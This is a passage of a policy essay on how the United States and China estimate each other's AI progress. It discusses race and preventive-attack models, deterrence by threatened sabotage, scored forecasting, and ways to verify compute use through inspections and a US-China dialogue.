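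A country that would tolerate a rival programme it knew was close to success will also tolerate one it only suspects is close. In the model, an attack is worthwhile only if the rival's success would shift the balance of power by more than the two sides would together lose by fighting. Nobody knows whether advanced AI would shift it that much. Overestimating how much AI adds to a country's military power could therefore be as dangerous as overestimating how close a rival is to success.

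AI also makes the problem worse than in the nuclear case because a company can finish a powerful internal model without announcing it. Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns at once when the rival has a bomb, for example because it tests one. With AI, the company's opponent would not know when it had become too late to attack.

Uncertainty can also encourage patience. *Peaceful Uncertainty* criticises models in which countries know in advance how the balance of power will shift. In its own model, countries have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. They still sometimes fight because they fear decline, but less often than the older models predict. A country that isn't sure its rival will overtake it has less reason to accept the certain costs of a war.

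This finding does not contradict Debs and Monteiro, because the two models describe different kinds of uncertainty. A government watching Chinese AI models improve by a few points every few months is estimating a trend, and it can wait for the next release. A government that suspects a secret national project must guess at a decision its rival has strong reason to hide. The second situation is much more likely to lead to an attack, and chip counts and released models provide little evidence of whether such a project exists.

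### What happens to safety in a race

Even without an attack, an overestimate can do harm by persuading a developer that it has no time to be careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this in *Racing to the Precipice*, which models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. Enmity is how strongly a team prefers winning safely to another team winning safely. They find that more teams and more enmity can raise the risk of disaster. They also find, to their surprise, that the risk rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

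The simplest case has two teams, each with a capability between 0 and 1, and each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. Solving the model for this case gives the following averages.

| What the teams know about capabilities | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 50% |
| Only their own | 67% |
| Their own and the rival's | 67% |

When neither team knows how capable either of them is, each chooses a middling level of safety. When both capabilities are public, the weaker team gives up safety to keep up, and the stronger team chooses as much safety as it can while staying ahead. The stronger team's safety level then equals its lead, so a lead of 0.4 means a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

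If the leader in this case overestimates its rival and thinks its lead is only 0.1, it reduces its safety level to 0.1 and still wins, but the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 per cent. If it slightly underestimates the rival and thinks its lead is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and narrowly loses to a team that took no precautions, which makes disaster certain.

The harm from an overestimate grows with the size of the error, while even a small underestimate can make the leader lose the race. This gives the leader a reason to assume that the rival is somewhat stronger than the leader's best estimate. That reason is weaker than it looks because it depends on the assumptions that the more capable project always wins and that losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader cared less about losing, it would gain less from cutting corners.

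Other assumptions in the model also matter for policy. One is that all safety work slows a team down, although some of it, such as finding out why an AI system misbehaves, may make the product better. Another is that each team chooses its safety level only once, whereas real developers can respond when a rival releases something.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager compare the same three states of knowledge in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, but relax the rule that the leader always wins. In their model, a lead only improves the odds of winning, and a race is more decisive when a small lead improves those odds a lot. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, those that are close compete harder and cut more corners, but those that are far apart have less reason to race.

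Whether accurate estimates make the AI race safer therefore depends on how close the United States and China really are. If the American lead is large, a government that overestimates China is racing unnecessarily, and better information should calm it. If the lead is small, better information could make the race more dangerous. Keeping both governments ignorant is impractical, however, because both already have estimates, and an official who knows little can still imagine a close race.

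### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose preventing an AI race by threatening to disrupt it. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any country that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Rivals might start with covert cyber attacks on a training run and, in the extreme, attack data centres.

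Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, analyse a similar arrangement, in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to interfere with it. Their main concern is that it remains stable only if countries can see much of each other's projects and can sabotage them. They think both conditions probably hold now, because training an advanced model takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

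They also say security must be strong enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for rival governments to see and interfere with each other's progress. If a company protected its methods perfectly, rival governments would lose the visibility that the arrangement relies on.

Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that the threat deters a secret project only if the chance of escaping detection, multiplied by the gain from success, is less than the project's cost. If the gain is 100, deterring a project that costs 20 requires a chance of detection of more than 80 per cent. The threshold rises to 95 per cent for a project that costs 5 and 99 per cent for one that costs 1. Developing a better algorithm can be both cheaper and harder to detect than a giant training run, so a threat of sabotage may deter the run but do little to deter the search for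 methods that would make it unnecessary.

These figures assume that an attack only deprives the rival of its gain. If the attack also did serious damage, a lower chance of detection would be enough. But a government that threatens more damage also does more harm when it is mistaken.

A government that underestimates a rival may not act until sabotage can no longer stop it, and a rival that expects this has less reason to fear sabotage. If the government overestimates the rival, it may mistake an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high when governments rely on the threat of sabotage, the same rating they give a race led by an American national project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, and relying on that threat is one of the alternatives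 to their own proposal. Their objection about visibility does not depend on supporting a halt.

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examines open attacks. The decision to attack involves much the same quantities as the threshold example: how much a rival would gain from AGI, whether an attack would stop it and what the attacker would lose. Hidden algorithms make the first two harder to judge. A government may fear a larger gain than it can see, which favours attacking, but it has less reason to attack if it can't be sure that destroying the buildings it can see would stop the programme.

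### How much time a lead buys

Dario Amodei connected the lead to safety in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that a slowdown by democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over China. If they slowed by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible to give democracies "breathing room". Qian, who quotes the essay, objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough.

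Amodei's argument closely resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader can take exactly as much safety precaution as its lead allows. An error in estimating the lead therefore becomes an error in how much time companies can spend on safety. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from about six weeks to eight months. If the true lead were eight months and the government believed it was six weeks, it would give up about six and a half months that its companies could have spent on safety. If the true lead were six weeks and the government believed it was eight months, companies could use the full eight months and China could end up about six and a half months ahead.

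Uncertainty has a cost even when the estimate is not biased. Suppose officials think the lead is equally likely to be anything between three and nine months, and that being overtaken would wipe out the benefit of slowing down. The benefit of a slowdown of b months is then, on average,

b × (9 − b) / 6

for any b between 3 and 9. This is highest at four and a half months, where the chance of being overtaken is 25 per cent and the average benefit equals about 3.4 safe months. If officials always knew the lead exactly, they could use all of it, which would be six months on average. So not knowing the size of the lead costs nearly half its value.

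The conclusion changes if being overtaken briefly is less serious. A Chinese model that was better for two months might do little lasting harm, and companies could then slow down by more than the expected lead. Amodei's limit is strictest if a small advantage in AI quickly becomes permanent, for example because the leading models greatly speed up the development of their successors.

Amodei also treats China's speed as independent of America's, although ChinaTalk's estimate implies that Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from following American ones. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones could still catch up with what was already public, but they would then have to find new methods themselves with far fewer chips. They would probably catch up about as soon as he fears but pull ahead more slowly.

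Extending the lead might give more time for safety, but Chinese officials who expected the United States to stay ahead permanently would have the motive Levy describes, to act before their position got worse. They can see less of the best American models than Washington can see of China's, and if they overestimated what American companies were hiding, they might conclude that sabotage was already justified.

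## Ways to make the estimates less wrong

A government can improve its estimates of a rival's AI by changing how its own agencies work, or by persuading the rival to disclose more. It can change its agencies without any other country's consent. But most of the agency changes American writers have proposed would reveal what a rival has already released or built, and few would reveal its internal models or methods.

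### Testing released models and forecasting the rest

When CAISI or UK AISI tests a foreign model soon after its release, the result shows how capable the model is and limits how long a wrong first impression can influence policy. With Kimi K3, the correction took about a week.

A prompt test can also help estimate a rival's algorithmic efficiency. Suppose an analyst knows that efficiency only to within a factor of three. She uses a prompt test to estimate the effective compute behind the rival's new model to within a factor of 1.5, and she knows the model's physical compute to within a factor of two. Dividing effective compute by physical compute gives her a second estimate of efficiency. If the errors are independent, combining the two estimates narrows her uncertainty to a factor of about 1.9. In practice, outsiders seldom know a single model's physical compute that well, and she would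 also have to allow for distillation.

Internal models are harder to estimate. The forecasting team that Tim Fist asked Congress for would mostly reduce underestimates, because it would replace the assumption that a rival still uses last year's methods with a forecast. It could begin with simple extrapolation, since Kimi K3 fell on the existing trend line for Chinese models. But a team whose job is to imagine hidden advances will tend to overestimate them, so it should also have to forecast delays and failed training runs, like the one DeepSeek had in 2025.

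The Techno-Economic Intelligence Center proposed in The Cipher Brief would address the neglect of companies. It could reveal who is hiring, who is buying chips and which laboratories matter, but it would learn about methods only if its sources included the engineers who use them. The essay also proposed regular net assessments of important technologies, which officials would brief to Congress and the public each year. A net assessment normally compares both sides' strengths and weaknesses, which an estimate of the capability gap requires. Another proposal was to give more of the Commerce Department's export-control staff security clearances so they could help decide what the agencies collect. That might have helped in 2025, when the department's figure for Huawei's output was far below the later shipment counts.

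Easier contact with industry would help analysts judge whether a published technique is new or already common in American laboratories. It would also expose them to more self-interested advice from companies. Talking to engineers and academics as well as company lobbyists, and recording who supplied each claim, would reduce that problem.

### Forecasts that someone can score

Surprise releases expose underestimates far more often than overestimates. Analysts can correct for this by writing down their forecasts in advance and checking all of them on a fixed date, including forecasts of events that did not happen.

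The forecasts have to be precise enough to score. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is too vague to score, unlike "a 60 per cent chance that Huawei ships more than 2 million AI chips in 2027".

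A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and an analyst who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The Brier score mixes bias with other kinds of error. To find bias alone, an agency could ask for median estimates, such as a number of chips or a date, and count how often the rival turns out stronger than estimated. An unbiased analyst would underestimate the rival about half the time. The table shows how lopsided the results must be for an unbiased analyst to have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing them, and how often this test would catch a biased analyst who underestimates the rival 70 per cent of the time.

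| Forecasts scored | Outcomes needed on one side | Chance of catching the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 15% |
| 20 | 15 | 42% |
| 50 | 33 | 78% |

A few surprise releases therefore cannot show whether a government is biased, even if nobody chose them for being surprising. The calculation also assumes the forecasts are independent, which Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts of Soviet forces were not.

Analysts can forecast many things about AI, such as chip shipments, test scores and when a Chinese model will match a named American one. Forecasts about internal models are harder to score, although companies eventually release or describe many of these models.

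### Competing analyses, and less debate

Competing analyses expose assumptions that each side used without stating them, such as the value of algorithmic efficiency, though they don't reveal the hidden quantities themselves. They can also go wrong. In the 1976 Team B exercise, outsiders who thought the official estimates were too low made large overestimates of their own. A better design would have one panel argue that the rival is stronger than the official estimate and another argue that it is weaker, using the same evidence. Each panel should disclose who employs its members and which earlier studies it drew on. It should also state exactly what it counted, to avoid another dispute like the one over Huawei's chips.

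In November 2026 current and former officials told Reuters that agencies now share and debate classified information less widely. The National Security Council has lost many staff since the start of Trump's term, and it meets less often to scrutinise intelligence on sensitive matters than it did under previous administrations. As a result, policymakers may receive intelligence that other agencies have not fully checked.

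In this example, officials disagreed over whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, and the council held no cabinet-level meeting on the question. The agencies kept their reports within the intelligence community and the cabinet, and two people told Reuters that Congress had not received them. The dispute concerned one person's loyalties, and Reuters did not report a similar failure over AI capabilities. Handling a dispute over AI capabilities this way would do at least as much harm, because the evidence is ambiguous and the answer depends on assumptions that only a sceptical colleague is likely to question.

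During the missile gap, debate between agencies preserved a dissenting view. Anyone who read the agreed estimate of June 1961 could see that Army and Navy intelligence thought the Soviet force was much smaller, although the estimate was not corrected until satellite photographs came in. If one agency had sent the same estimate straight to the president, he would have had no reason to doubt it.

### What inspectors could see

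Governments could also let each other check how they use large-scale compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, says inspectors must confirm both that a country's declared use is what it claims and that it has no undeclared use. The methods in the table come from this paper and from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

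| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Number and location of chips | Shows nothing about models |
| Sensors classify workloads from power use or traffic between chips | Whether the chips are training a large model | A state could disguise the signals |
| Verifiers re-run samples of declared training | Whether the declared code and data produced the declared model | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
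| Approved tests run inside a sealed part of the chip | Capability of a declared internal model | Current chips may not resist a hostile state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden models, secret projects and, in principle, methods | Insiders may stay loyal or lie well |

Only the first and last of these are close to ready. Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as a government let them in, and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that most of the rest need years of research.

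One approach in that report would help determine whether a building's chips are training models or serving customers, which satellites cannot show. Engineers would group the chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still serve users, because text takes up little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires exchanging far more data.

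For training that a country declares, verifiers would add up chip-hours. If they can account for nearly all the time that a site's chips were available, too little remains for a secret run. The amount that counts as too little shrinks as training methods improve. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and verifiers account for 95 per cent of its chip-hours in a month. The remaining 5 per cent is 3.6 million chip-hours, more than the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported using to train V3. If methods improve threefold a year, the same remainder will provide three times as much effective compute a year later. The verification report lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties for this reason.

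None of the technical methods would reliably reveal a new algorithm. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that inspectors do not intrude on smaller work. Researchers could discover a better training procedure in experiments below that scale. Even if a developer used the procedure in a large declared run, the technology would be designed to let verifiers check the code without being able to copy it.

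This is less of a problem for an intelligence estimate than it sounds. If analysts could test a rival's best internal model, they could judge the present capability gap without knowing the model's methods. To forecast how quickly the gap will change, they would still need to know something about those methods, which they would probably learn only from human sources.

### The dialogue and the outside evaluators

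Washington and Beijing have begun to talk but have agreed on no such checks. In July 2026 former American officials argued that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first round took place in September, under the two countries' trade negotiations. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one, and the next round was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. The two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua 2026, *Urgent*).

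In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. If both governments tested in similar ways, each could interpret the other's results more easily, but the plan would not oblige either to share them.

The planned US-China incident channel might reveal more about AI capabilities than its designers intend. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. A report of such a break-in would show that somebody's agent was capable of it. Triolo said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. He thought the channel's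 survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

In November Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the commitment did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Neither government can learn what the other's systems can do from an agreement it cannot check. Chris McGuire said at a panel discussion that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

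American companies have separately promised to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his essay on pacing, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear whether any evaluator has started work under these pledges. Evaluators with full access could see internal models, but only American ones. Their findings would help Washington measure the gap, which requires knowing the true American position, and would also help Beijing if published.

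### Proof that gives something away

The main objection to showing a rival more is that convincing evidence may also help it. A full inspection of code would reveal the method, and a list of data centres would identify targets for sabotage. Even a test score shows a rival that a result is possible. The Soviet bomb project benefited from knowing that the American one had shown a bomb was possible.

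In a confidential test, both sides would approve the code, the model would stay encrypted, and only the score would be revealed. But each side would have to trust the chips that ran the test, and Baker and colleagues point out that a supplier might be untrustworthy. Chinese officials would have to rule out a hidden back door in an Nvidia chip, and American officials would have to do the same for a Huawei chip.

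Companies could disclose some useful facts without any of this equipment. If a developer published the date it finished training each model, analysts could correct for release delays. Publishing the date would not reveal the training method. A company could lie about the date, though many employees would know.

The second objection is that a weak state may not want its rival to know the truth. Khrushchev's claims about mass-produced missiles worked only because Americans could not count the missiles, and an inspection in 1961 would have found four. Strong states also refuse inspections, to protect their methods, so an outsider cannot tell from a refusal whether a state is weak. Reliable confidential tests would remove that reason for refusing and make refusal stronger evidence of weakness. Weak states therefore have an incentive to obstruct the development of such tests.

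More openness may not always be safer, because in some models of AI races, closely matched rivals take more risks when each can see how near the other is.

China would lose most from an accurate count of its chips, because it has far fewer than the United States and some of them are smuggled. The United States would lose most from tests of its unreleased models, which are probably better than China's. Each government would therefore prefer the inspection that exposes the other, so an agreement would probably have to exchange access to Chinese data centres for test results from American laboratories.
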